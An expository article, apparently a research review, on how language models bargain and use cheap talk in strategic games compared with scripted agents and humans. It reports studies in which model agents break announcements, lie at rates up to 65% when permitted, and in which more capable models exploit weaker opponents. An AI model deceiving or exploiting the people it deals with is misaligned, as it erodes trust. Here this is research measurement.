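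When both players are equally patient and there is no deadline, the equilibrium at d = 0.9 is less than three percentage points from an even split. An experimenter who tests a model only in that version can hardly tell whether it has worked out the equilibrium or just splits things in half. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and found the models consistently "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging". But these labels can describe different behaviour. In a short game where player 2 makes the last offer, a fair player 1 would ask for half, while one playing the equilibrium would ask for much less.

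### When nobody knows what a deal is worth to the other side

Real bargainers rarely know each other's patience or valuations. Suppose a seller has no use for an object, and a buyer is equally likely to value it at 10 or at 4. If the seller can make only one offer, asking for 10 earns 5 on average, while asking for 4 earns a certain 4. The seller should therefore ask for 10, even though half the time the buyer will refuse and they will lose a possible gain of 4. Failed deals are therefore part of equilibrium play. With several rounds, the outcome also depends on what each side infers from an unexpected offer, and there may be many equilibria.

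Researchers have therefore used other standards. They can calculate the largest total gain the players could have shared, or compare a language model with a fixed set of rival programs in the same market.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, took the first approach. They had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two each accepted or rejected the offer. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade. Each player made three proposals, and players could not send messages.

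The researchers computed the highest total gain that any rearrangement of the chips could produce without making anyone worse off. Suppose, for example, that there are only blue and green chips, and the three players value each blue chip at 20, 50 and 90 cents. The third player has ten green chips. Four of them compensate the first player for ten blue chips, and the other six buy six blue chips from the second player. The total gain is 10 × $0.70 + 6 × $0.40 = $9.40. All of it goes to the third player, so the first two have no reason to agree to these trades. The figure is an upper limit on the total gain, whereas Rubinstein's solution predicts what self-interested players will do.

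### Similar totals from different trades

Qian and colleagues first ran the chip game with 216 people, who were paid their gains from one randomly chosen game in cash. They then gave the same starting chips and private values to groups of language models and groups of scripted players. The models were the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The scripted player, a Bayesian agent, assigns a probability to every combination of values its rivals might have. It assumes they will accept any trade that benefits them, and it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. After each reply, it discards the combinations that the reply rules out. For example, if a rival refuses to give up two green chips, worth a dollar together, for three red ones, the agent infers that the rival values three red chips at no more than a dollar.

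In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the maximum gain and human groups 59%. Across versions with two to four colours, GPT-4o and human groups achieved between 54% and 69%, the Bayesian agents 74% to 80%, and Gemini 42% to 45%. Qian and colleagues also prompted the models to generate several proposals and choose among them, but this did not help much.

People and GPT-4o earned similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and most of their proposals would have earned them something. The models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have earned them little or lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted their proposals. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and their rivals often refused.

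These refusals are not necessarily a sign of bad bargaining. A Bayesian agent refuses a trade only if it would not gain from it or does not have the chips. Each refusal uses up one of the proposer's turns but also reveals something about the other players' values. A person may refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair, and both sides can then miss a gain. The same rejection rate could therefore reflect more missed gains among people than among Bayesian agents.

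The researchers also checked whether each trade made the player miss a better one later. In one game, a player gave nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red, a trade worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o agents often missed better trades this way because they committed their chips early. This kind of regret differs from regret in the game-theoretic sense because it relies on hindsight, and nobody could have known that the second offer was coming.

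Every group contained only one kind of player, so the results may not hold for mixed groups or for people. The Bayesian agents' central assumption, that rivals accept any profitable offer, is true of copies of themselves but probably not of people. The models may have lost little by being generous because they also received generous offers from the rest of their group. A Bayesian agent in that group would mostly have received generous offers without making them.

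Newer models may also behave differently. Qian and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games of dividing items, negotiating treaties and setting budgets. More capable models increased the total gain but also took more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current leading models, so GPT-4o's generosity in 2024 is a poor guide to how today's strongest models would treat a weaker partner.

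### Language models in a market with scripted rivals

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, published in November 2026, put negotiators into a simulated freight market. Shippers want to move goods cheaply, and carriers want a high price for moving them. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at once, with six turns each, and neither may withdraw a concession. A matching procedure then pairs them up, with each shipper preferring the carrier that agreed to the lowest price and each carrier preferring the shipper that agreed to the highest. A negotiator can therefore reach a deal and still lose it to a rival.

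The researchers built nine programs and fixed their behaviour before the tournament. The simplest, R, makes each concession half the size of the last. OPT2 draws a line through the other side's past offers, extends it to estimate what that side will accept, and makes the offer with the best expected result. ML2 is trained to imitate OPT2's offers and has a separate component that decides when to accept.

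Even among these scripted programs, the outcome depended on which program was used and which side it played. When nine carriers faced nine shippers, R did worst of all the carriers, losing an average of $45.80 per negotiation relative to the route's reference price (95% interval: $31.00 to $59.00), but it came second among the shippers. ML2 had the highest average among carriers and the second lowest among shippers.

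In a smaller market, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, for 40 simulated days in each role. Each model competed with R, OPT2 and ML2 on its own side and bargained with four programs on the other. It received its legal price limits and the history of each negotiation, and replied with structured moves such as an offer and an amount. The table gives averages in dollars per day, with 95% intervals in brackets.

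| Negotiator | Carrier: matched | Carrier: margin | Shipper: matched | Shipper: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 100% | 69 (67 to 71) | 99% | 1,118 (1,055 to 1,180) |
| OPT2 | 100% | 64 (62 to 66) | 100% | 1,149 (1,082 to 1,211) |
| R | 100% | −61 (−69 to −53) | 100% | 1,163 (1,102 to 1,225) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −18 (−33 to −4) | 50% | 3 (0 to 8) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80% | −64 (−88 to −41) | 97% | 463 (294 to 652) |
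| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90% | −65 (−90 to −39) | 95% | 380 (225 to 559) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −113 (−134 to −91) | 100% | 549 (390 to 716) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | −136 (−157 to −113) | 60% | 407 (229 to 611) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −88 (−114 to −60) | 100% | 585 (418 to 757) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 25 (6 to 43) | 97% | 1,264 (1,074 to 1,454) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | −21 (−45 to 1) | 100% | 909 (742 to 1,083) |
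| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3% | 0 (−1 to 0) | 3% | 4 (0 to 11) |

The language models lost to OPT2 and ML2 by a statistically significant margin in 32 of 36 comparisons and never won. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and another four were inconclusive. Most of the models therefore made deals nearly as often as the scripts, but on worse terms. Llama 3.1 8B found a match every day in both roles, yet as a shipper it earned about half as much as the scripts.

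The scoring sometimes ranks no deal above a permitted deal. On a route with a reference price of $2,000, a carrier may charge between $1,850 and $2,150, but a price of $1,900 scores −100, while no deal scores 0. Two of the four wins against R came from Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 70B, which mostly failed to find a match and so avoided R's losses. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B beat R by getting better prices.

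DeepSeek-R1 70B rarely got as far as bargaining, because its average response took about 92 seconds and the limit was 90. The researchers ran the models on a workstation whose graphics card could not hold the largest ones in memory, so the low match rate reflects the hardware as much as the model.

Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the other language models. As a shipper, it had the highest average profit of all twelve negotiators, although its lead over each script was small enough to be due to chance. Its results show that language models can reach prices like those of good scripts in this market, but most of the models tested did not. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, and each had only one prompt. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues disclose that they work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software.

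### Why a script might ignore the equilibrium

The GLEE competition is a much larger comparison, in which agents bargain, negotiate prices and try to persuade buyers. Their opponents include people, language-model agents and programs run by the organisers. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an entry that never calls a language model during play. It follows written rules and fills in message templates.

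In the bargaining games, the players divide a pot by alternating offers, as in Rubinstein's game. A simple program could calculate and play the predicted shares, but it would not necessarily score well, because the competition compares agents with other players rather than with the equilibrium. It ranks each payoff among those that others have earned in the same role under the same conditions, then adjusts for the opponent's strength. An equilibrium payoff of 34% of the pot would score badly if most players in that position had received half.

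Srivastava and Aqlan therefore set the agent's demands mainly by past results. Early in a game, the agent aims for what only the top 10% of players have earned in its position. It lowers its target over time, eventually to a payoff that three quarters of players have beaten. The equilibrium share enters only as one limit among several. If e is the equilibrium share and t is the target from past play, the most that the agent will demand is

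min(max(min(e, 0.70), t, 0.52), 0.80)

If a ten-round deadline gives an equilibrium share of 0.343 and the target is 0.55, the formula gives 0.55, so the agent ignores the low equilibrium share. If the equilibrium share is 0.91 and the target is 0.60, the formula gives 0.70, because opponents would probably refuse 9% of the pot.

The agent played 117,280 games and finished with an overall rating of 2056. Its rating was highest in persuasion (2199), followed by bargaining (2031) and price negotiation (1938). Srivastava and Aqlan had four agents, all of which ended up using the same rules. The competition ranked each account by its best agent, so their placing of 26th out of 71 was based on a different copy, rated 2098. The four copies' bargaining ratings ranged from 1987 to 2231. Some of this spread may come from a 45-hour experiment in which three of them used altered rules, but it also suggests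 that chance affected the placing.

The result still shows that a cheap script can compete in a field where the organisers expected entrants to use leading language models. The agent did so by exploiting how that field plays rather than by playing the equilibrium. Srivastava and Aqlan estimate from replayed games that removing the targets and limits would have lowered its rating by 274 to 330 points per bargaining game, or about 3 to 4 percentile points.

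Players in the competition also departed from Rubinstein's prediction. Srivastava and Aqlan estimated the smallest share that opponents would accept. In one common set of conditions, with the agent's own discount factor at 0.95, a typical opponent with a discount factor of 0.8 accepted 28% of the pot, and one that lost nothing by waiting held out for 51% or 52%. For a game with no deadline, the theory predicts 17% and 100%. The comparison is rough because these games had a known last round, but it suggests that opponents with more bargaining power demanded more, though the increase was much smaller than predicted because their demands were pulled towards an even split.

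In games where the players knew neither each other's discount factor nor the deadline, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of half the pot, but only 61% of offers of 48%. A player who cared only about money would treat the two offers almost the same. Even so, a version of the agent that always opened with an even split and settled for less early on lost 188 ± 60 rating points per game. It made more deals in the first round but gave up too much to get them.

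Opponents protected their share far less when they negotiated over prices. Late in some games, the agent asked for a price that left the other side with almost none of the gain. Opponents accepted 670 of 738 such offers, and the agent typically took 99% of the gain. The agent used this tactic only where it had already worked ten times out of ten, so the acceptance rate would be lower elsewhere. Opponents may have protected their share less because a price, unlike a proposed split of a pot, does not show how the gain is divided.

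### Which negotiator would people choose?

Scripts and models can also compete in an empirical game, where people choose which agent to send and a table gives the payoffs for each combination of agents. Smithline and colleagues built such a game in 2025 from nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and hand-written baselines. The agents divided sets of items that each side valued differently.

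Because the two sides value the items differently, who gets which item affects both total value and envy. Suppose one side values a book at 6 and a hat at 4, and the other values them at 3 and 7. If the first takes the book and the second the hat, they get 13 in total, and neither envies the other. If they swap, they get only 7, and each envies the other. Smithline and colleagues therefore looked at more than who got the larger share. They measured total value, envy and each agent's regret when agents met in the proportions given by the game's equilibria.

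OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total value and fairness, and they were the hardest to exploit. A rigid script named Tough did well against Gemini and Claude models, revealing weaknesses that might not have appeared against more accommodating opponents. Adding strategic advice to the prompt reduced obvious mistakes.

A script that exploits a model would not necessarily replace it. Suppose two models earn 5 each when they bargain with each other, a tough script earns 8 from a model and leaves it 2, and two tough scripts never agree and earn nothing. If 40% of agents are models and 60% are scripts, both kinds earn 3.2 on average, so neither is the better choice. People choosing freely between the two could end up with this mix, although everyone would earn 5 if they all used the model. A tournament that reports only how scripts do against models would make the tough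 script look like the best choice.

### What equal payoffs can hide

Bargainers can earn the same average payoff in different ways, and the differences would matter if conditions changed. In a game with a pot of 1, where each round of delay multiplies payoffs by d = 0.9, a player averages 0.45 if it always agrees to an even split in the second round. So does a player that splits evenly in the first round in nine games out of ten and fails to agree in the other, and so does one that always accepts 45% in the first round. The first player would earn more by agreeing sooner, the second by reaching agreement more often, and the third by getting a larger share.

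Besides ML2, the nine programs in the freight tournament included RL, which learned by trial and error in one-to-one negotiations without rivals. With nine negotiators on each side, RL and ML2 had similar average margins as carriers, but RL made fewer deals at better prices. The researchers then removed two negotiators from one side of the market at a time.

| Market | ML2: matched | ML2: margin | RL: matched | RL: margin |
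|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine carriers, nine shippers | 79% | $98.50 | 62% | $90.40 |
| Seven carriers, nine shippers | 84% | $111.90 | 84% | $142.00 |
| Nine carriers, seven shippers | 62% | $65.10 | 16% | $40.80 |

When carriers were scarce, RL's high prices let it earn more than every other carrier. When shippers were scarce, they could turn to a cheaper carrier, and RL lost most of its deals. In the balanced market, this risk showed in the difference in deal rates but not in the averages.

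How offers change during a negotiation can matter too. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared how people and four language models made concessions, fitting a curve to each sequence of offers to measure their timing and rigidity. People adjusted smoothly to the situation, while the models started at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and aimed for fixed points regardless of their bargaining power. The paper also reports that better models did not negotiate better. That is hard to reconcile with *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, though four models are much weaker evidence of a trend than the thirty in that paper.

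When a test uses only one set of conditions, it is easy to miss that a model asks for the same share whatever the conditions. In Rubinstein's game, a model that always asks for 53% as first proposer would be almost exactly at equilibrium when both discount factors are 0.9. If its partner's factor fell to 0.8, the model could have asked for 71%. If its own factor fell to 0.8 instead, its partner should concede at most 36%, so a scripted equilibrium player would reject the demand for 53%.

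## Does talking before the move change where a game ends?

Unlike an accepted offer in bargaining, which settles the game, cheap talk is not binding. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag" loses nothing by saying it and can still go after a hare. Whether such a message should change anything depends on the game.

### When is an announcement worth believing?

In the stag hunt from the first section, two stag hunters earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other does. If A announces stag and B believes it, B's best response is stag, and A then does best by hunting stag too. An announcement is self-enforcing if the speaker earns the most by carrying it out once the listener believes it. "I will hunt hare" is also self-enforcing. Both equilibria exist without talk, but talk gives the players a way to settle on the better one.

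In the prisoner's dilemma, hunting stag is dominated. A does best by hunting hare whatever B believes, so an announcement of stag is not self-enforcing. Talk therefore adds no new equilibrium outcome to a single game.

Even in a stag hunt, listeners may have reason to doubt what their partner announces. Suppose a hare hunter earns 3 when its partner hunts stag but only 1 when both hunt hare, perhaps because they compete for the same hares. A player then wants its partner to hunt stag whatever it plans to do itself, so it would announce stag either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990. It is weaker in the original version, where a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading its partner.

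There is also always an equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium, in which talk has no effect. If listeners ignore every message, speakers may as well talk at random, and if speakers talk at random, listeners lose nothing by ignoring them. Every equilibrium of the silent game is therefore still an equilibrium when the players can talk, so we can't predict from theory alone whether two hunters who talk will do better than two who don't.

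Players can also use talk as a shared coin toss. In the Battle of the Sexes example from the section on scripted opponents, matching on one option gives the players 10 and 7, matching on the other gives them 7 and 10, and a mismatch gives them nothing. The players can both call heads or tails at the same moment, then take the first option if the calls match and the second if they don't. As long as one player calls at random, the other can't change the odds. Neither gains by abandoning the chosen option, so this is an equilibrium, and each earns 8.5 on average, compared with about 4.1 in the mixed equilibrium of the game without talk.

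People don't follow this theory closely. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts, and receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the senders' incentives.

### Talk in stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

In *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), Hua, Liu and colleagues had pairs of language models play single games, either in silence or after four rounds of negotiation. Each figure below covers ten games.

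| Model | Both hunt stag: silent | Both hunt stag: after talk | Both defect in the dilemma: silent | Both defect in the dilemma: after talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| o1 | 10% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

In the stag hunt, talking before the move led all four models to the better equilibrium, as theory allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led three of them away from mutual defection, the only equilibrium. In theory, talk should not have this effect on players who care only about their own payoffs. The fourth model, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, kept defecting.

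Hua and colleagues attribute the change to undue trust in the other player's statements, but trust alone can't explain it. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player earned 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating with one, so the more firmly a selfish player believes a promise to cooperate, the more it expects to gain by defecting. The models seem to have put some weight on keeping their own word or on the joint payoff.

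Negotiation also gives a model more text in which to work out its move. In Hua and colleagues' Escalation Game, the first player can end the game at once with 0 for each side, or escalate. If it escalates and both sides play their best responses from then on, each ends with −1, so it should end the game at once. The players have nothing to coordinate, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached this outcome in 60% of games with negotiation and in none without it. Hua and colleagues suggest that the agents used the conversation to deliberate. Researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from that of communication by giving silent players the same amount of private space to reason.

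Talking before the move can change where a game ends, even if each player says only one word. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups of four different models played a stag hunt that paid off only if all four hunted stag. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each model could broadcast a single word before moving.

The benefit depends on the players keeping their word. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) repeated the four-player game over five rounds and replaced one model with a scripted liar that always announced "stag" and always hunted hare. Each player earned 10 for a successful stag hunt, 3 for hunting hare and nothing for a failed stag hunt. The other players could see every past message and move. In the first round, 98% of them hunted stag, which was a reasonable response to four announcements of "stag". From the second round on, hunting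 stag against this script was certain to earn nothing, but 43% still hunted stag in the second round and 38% in the last.

A script that acts on the first announcement and hunts hare after the first betrayal would average 2.4 per round. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which usually gave up on cooperation, averaged 2.42. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which usually kept trying to cooperate, averaged 0.45. By persisting, these two models missed the best response, which was to hunt hare, and they could not reach a better equilibrium because mutual stag hunting was no longer possible.

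### Steadier play is not always equilibrium play

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) reported a much larger experiment with four small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Copies of each model played one another in ten-round games with two actions, A and B. In half of the 19,200 games, each player sent one short sentence before every move. On average, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

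Players choosing at random would switch half the time, so randomness alone doesn't explain how often the silent players switched. Most silent copies of Qwen and Granite alternated strictly between A and B, and these two models accounted for most of the effect of messages. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Messages significantly increased switching in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, all five with a story about friends or colleagues.

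To check whether the steadier play was equilibrium play, the table shows how many of the joint outcomes reported by Lorè and colleagues were pure equilibria of a single round. The four games use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different arrangements. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, they include Harmony, where A is always the better choice, and Snowdrift, where each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other.

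| Game | Equilibria of one round | Rounds in equilibrium: silent | Rounds in equilibrium: messages | Both choose A: silent | Both choose A: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both B | 25% | 8% | 42% | 72% |
| Snowdrift | One A, one B | 27% | 18% | 48% | 75% |
| Stag hunt | Both A or both B | 70% | 87% | 56% | 83% |
| Harmony | Both A | 58% | 83% | 58% | 83% |

Messages moved play closer to equilibrium in two games and further from it in the other two. In all four, they increased the share of rounds in which both players chose A by 26 to 30 points. The action that benefits both players was always labelled A, so a habit of choosing A would produce the same pattern. Sobotka and colleagues showed that some models prefer that letter even when B has the higher payoff. Swapping the labels would show how much of the shift towards A came from the letter.

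The single-round game may also be the wrong standard. The prompt said the game would last an undetermined number of rounds, so the threat of retaliation could make constant cooperation an equilibrium, as in the first section. With these payoffs, this again requires the chance of another round to be at least one half, in both Snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma. Lorè and colleagues did not report whether the models punished cheating, so it is unclear whether the steady choice of A was an equilibrium of the repeated game.

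In Harmony, a selfish script would choose A every time and earn 5 per round against a copy of itself. Without messages, copies of Qwen chose A only half the time and earned 2.4 per round. Messages raised their earnings to 4.7, mostly by correcting a mistake that a sensible script wouldn't make.

It is less clear that the content of the messages produced the effect. The prompt told players not to disclose their actions or strategy in their messages. The researchers also took decisions from games with messages, kept the history fixed and changed only the latest text. For Qwen, the partner's message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 points compared with no text, and four unrelated sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7. But when the researchers presented those four sentences as the partner's message, switching rose by 8 points.

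Messages cut Granite's switching by 74 points over whole games, but deleting only the latest message made almost no difference. Its steadiness probably came from earlier messages, from writing its own messages, or from a history that was already steady. A theory in which players respond to what others announce doesn't cover the last two.

### The sustainability game

The sustainability game from the first section tests announcements in a much less orderly setting. Bhandary and colleagues ran it with copies of gpt-5-mini in June 2026. Each of the twenty players has about five randomly assigned neighbours and starts with 5 black blocks (polluting industry), 10 green blocks (clean industry) and 5 red blocks (weapons). The shared stock, or biosphere, consists of brown blocks. For up to 40 turns, players use their industry to build or convert blocks, and each may attack one neighbour per turn.

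An attacker wins if it has more red blocks than its target. Both then lose as many red blocks as the target had, and the attacker takes one industrial block for each red block it has left, starting with the black ones. For example, an attacker with 9 red blocks that beats a target with 5 keeps 4 and takes 4 black blocks. A player with no industrial blocks left is out. Each turn, the biosphere shrinks according to the number of black blocks and the number of red blocks that each player holds in excess of its green ones. Unless the biosphere runs out, players win by surviving to the last turn or by being the only one left.

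The rules don't assign payoffs to these endings, so we can't compute a Nash equilibrium without adding an assumption. Suppose that players want only to survive, and that each polluting block uses up one brown block per turn. If nobody did anything, the players would use up 100 brown blocks per turn, or 4,000 in the whole game. The main experiment started with 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000, so everyone would survive, with about 48% of the stock left on average. If all players converted their black blocks to green early on, almost nothing would be lost. Either way, everyone survives, so nobody could gain by changing strategy alone, and a very short script could play such an equilibrium.

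The language models ended far from the equilibrium, both with and without announcements. In the condition with announcements, each player could tell its neighbours whether it would attack next turn, and whom, but did not have to do what it announced.

| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in extinction | 40% | 7% |
| Runs with several survivors at the end | 60% | 88% |
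| Runs with one player left | 0% | 5% |
| Share of the biosphere left | 26% | 42% |
| Share of players surviving | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that announcements reorganised the conflict without reducing it, as many players were eliminated while a smaller group survived on a better-preserved biosphere. The fall in extinction is large, but if the 40% represents six of 15 runs, with five runs at each starting level, it is compatible with true rates from 16% to 68%.

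The survival figures are harder to interpret. The reported average survival without announcements is 0.65, but it could not have exceeded 0.60 if every player in the extinct runs had counted as lost. The figure must therefore include players who were still in the game when the biosphere ran out, even though they lost under the rules. The share of players who survived in a run that did not collapse could be from 25% to 60% without announcements and from 28% to 35% with them, so announcements may have lowered a player's real chance of survival or slightly raised it.

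The rise in attacks may also reflect longer games. If runs that ended in extinction lasted 30 turns on average and the others 40, there would be about 8.4 attacks per turn without announcements and 8.5 with them. But fewer players would have been left to make those attacks, so each survivor would have attacked more often. Fighting may even have protected the biosphere, because every successful attack destroys weapons on both sides, so a larger remaining biosphere is not in itself evidence of restraint.

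### Permission to lie and a memory for lies

In some runs with announcements, the prompt told players that they were allowed to lie. In these runs, the share of players surviving rose from 26% to 40%, or from 32% to 47% when players also saw a record of how truthful their neighbours had been. The share of the biosphere left rose by 6 to 7 points, and attacks rose from 312–321 per run to about 345. As the first section described, the record had a larger effect on the biosphere, and extinction fell from 13% of runs without it to none with it.

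The biosphere figures are not fully consistent. Runs under the four combinations of these two settings kept between 40% and 61% of the stock. The simple average of the four is 50%, but Bhandary and colleagues report 42% for all runs with announcements. The direction of each effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

An announcement counted as a lie if the player's next move did not match it. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when it permitted lying. Most of the increase came from announcements in which a player named one target and then attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of all announcements. Threats that players did not carry out were also common. The record of past truthfulness barely changed the overall rate of lying.

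Only 0.4% to 2% of announcements were promises of peace that the player then broke by attacking. This doesn't show that promises of peace were reliable, because the share also depends on how often players made them. If 10% of announcements promised peace, a rate of 2% would mean that players broke one promise in five.

In a further test, the experimenter accurately stated in the prompt how much of the biosphere was left. This did not have the same effect as the record of truthfulness. When the stock started at 10,000, informed players kept 57% of it, compared with 73% without the information. When it started at 2,000, every run still ended in extinction, but attacks fell from 284 to 223. The paper's abstract reports that the information reduced depletion, which contradicts the result for the larger stock.

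In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues studied an earlier version of the game that used GPT-4o-mini, had no announcements and always showed players the state of the biosphere. They gave some agents short written strategies. Depending on the instructions, populations could fight until one player was left or exhaust the biosphere. Where the game ends therefore depends on how the prompt tells the agents to play as well as on whether they can talk.

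### What the scripted baseline can show

Bhandary and colleagues' scripted players have seven fixed numbers that determine what they build and three that determine how they attack. The attack numbers set how rich a target a player prefers, how many weapons it will risk, and how likely it is to attack once it has picked a target. All twenty players in a run share the same randomly drawn numbers.

With a starting stock of 10,000, the 1% of scripted runs closest to the language models' runs clustered around particular levels of aggression, risk-taking and preference for rich targets. These levels roughly describe how the models played on average.

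A baseline like this can show which outcomes the rules of the game allow. If no script had come close to the models' curves, the models would have been doing something that fixed preferences can't reproduce. A close match shows that talk is not necessary to produce those curves. But even the full set of scripted runs can't show where scripted players usually end, because the results depend on the range from which the researchers drew the scripts' numbers. With a range that favoured aggressive scripts, more runs would have ended in ruin. To compare endings, researchers would have to choose scripts on independent grounds, such as how well they fit human play or the models' silent games, and then count how often each population ends in extinction.

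These scripts also don't take announcements as input, so turning announcements on can't change their play. They can serve as a baseline for the silent models, but not for the effect of talk.

### What should a scripted player say?

A fair test of talk needs a script with rules for speaking and for listening. In theory, the simplest listener ignores every message, as in a babbling equilibrium. A more useful one tracks whether its partner's announcements were true. In the first stag hunt, hunting stag is worthwhile on average if the partner does the same with probability at least 3/4. A script could therefore follow an announcement of "stag" only if at least three quarters of the partner's earlier ones were true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found that some frontier language models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting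 payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

The obvious ways to handle a scripted player's messages each answer a different question. A silent scripted partner shows how a model plays when it receives no messages, but a condition in which neither player can talk is a better baseline.

A truthful script makes the move it announces, so it has in effect committed itself, and its announcements are no longer cheap talk in the usual sense. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) discusses games in which players watch each other prepare and can't immediately undo their preparations. A player can then safely follow a partner who has prepared to cooperate. A truthful script offers similar safety once the model has learned that the script tells the truth. In matching pennies, the model could use the announcements to win every round.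 The script also can't react to what it hears in the same round. If it has announced stag and its partner announces hare, it has to hunt stag anyway and earns nothing.

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents talk freely, send each other sequences of ten numbers, receive random numbers from a computer program, or play without messages. The random numbers test whether the mere presence of a message changes play. In stag hunts played once between an agent told to be cooperative and one told to be selfish, conversation reduced cooperation compared with silence or random numbers, so talk doesn't always move play to the better equilibrium. Messages made no visible difference in the game they call Snowdrift, but the payoffs they print for it are those of a prisoner's dilemma, where theory predicts that messages have no effect.

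Templates keep the wording the same for both kinds of player. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned announcements to the models instead of letting them write their own, to separate skill at communicating from willingness to break a promise. Lorè and colleagues also tested fixed sentences, including "I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round", and found that the effect of a message depended on the partner's previous move. Compared with a cooperative message, a selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points after the partner had chosen A, but lowered it by 24 points after the partner had chosen B. A scripted player that always sends the same sentence can therefore influence a model differently from round to round.

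The most informative design would keep a script's rule for choosing moves fixed and change only its messages. For example, tit-for-tat could play the same model in silence, with truthful announcements, with random ones and with a template that always promises cooperation. If the model's moves differ between these conditions, the messages caused the difference. Every version should describe the channel in the same way. In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, all four players hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt told them they could see only their neighbours' messages, and in 100% when the same messages were hidden but the prompt didn't say so. However, the second prompt also left out the number of players, so a player may not have known that any messages were missing.

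Scripts that send messages would also provide a baseline for the lie rates in the sustainability game. Suppose a script announced an attack on its preferred target and then attacked with its usual probability of 70%. It would fail to carry out 30% of its threats without trying to deceive anyone, and it would sometimes attack someone else because its preferred target had changed by the next turn. Some of the models' 44% lie rate may have arisen in the same way.

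## How are players' claims checked against their moves?

The sustainability game's rule for spotting lies compares each announcement with the player's next move. This works when a message can only say whom the player will attack. Players who write freely also make conditional promises, promises they have no way to keep, and statements about the past, and the rule would misjudge many of these.

### From a message to a verdict

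The experimenter first needs a record of the claim. The safest method is to have each player enter its claim, such as "stag" or "hare", in a fixed field before it moves. Alternatively, players can write freely and the experimenter can extract the claims afterwards. This keeps the conversation natural, but the extraction can introduce errors.

The experimenter then writes down what would fulfil the claim, preferably before seeing any moves. If a hunter writes "I'll go for the stag if you do" and its partner hunts hare, the hunter has neither kept nor broken its promise. If a firm in the quantity game writes "I'll make about 3", the experimenter has to decide whether 3.3 is close enough.

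The experimenter must also decide how to match a claim to moves when it covers more than one round. If a firm promises to hold a price for a month of thirty daily rounds but undercuts from the fifth day onwards, the experimenter can count one broken promise or 26 daily ones.

Finally, each claim gets a code, such as kept, broken, condition not met, impossible to keep, or too vague to judge. Statements of fact need a different test, because no later move can make them true or false. If a shopkeeper tells a supplier that another supplier has offered a lower price, the experimenter has to check which offers the shopkeeper had received by then.

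### Why a player might not do what it said

A player that announces one move while planning another has lied. But a hunter that announces stag and then hears its partner announce hare may change its mind for a good reason, since hunting hare is its best response if it believes the partner. Experimenters can test for this by hiding the partner's announcement in some runs. If the hunter still hunts hare just as often in those runs, the announcement was not the reason.

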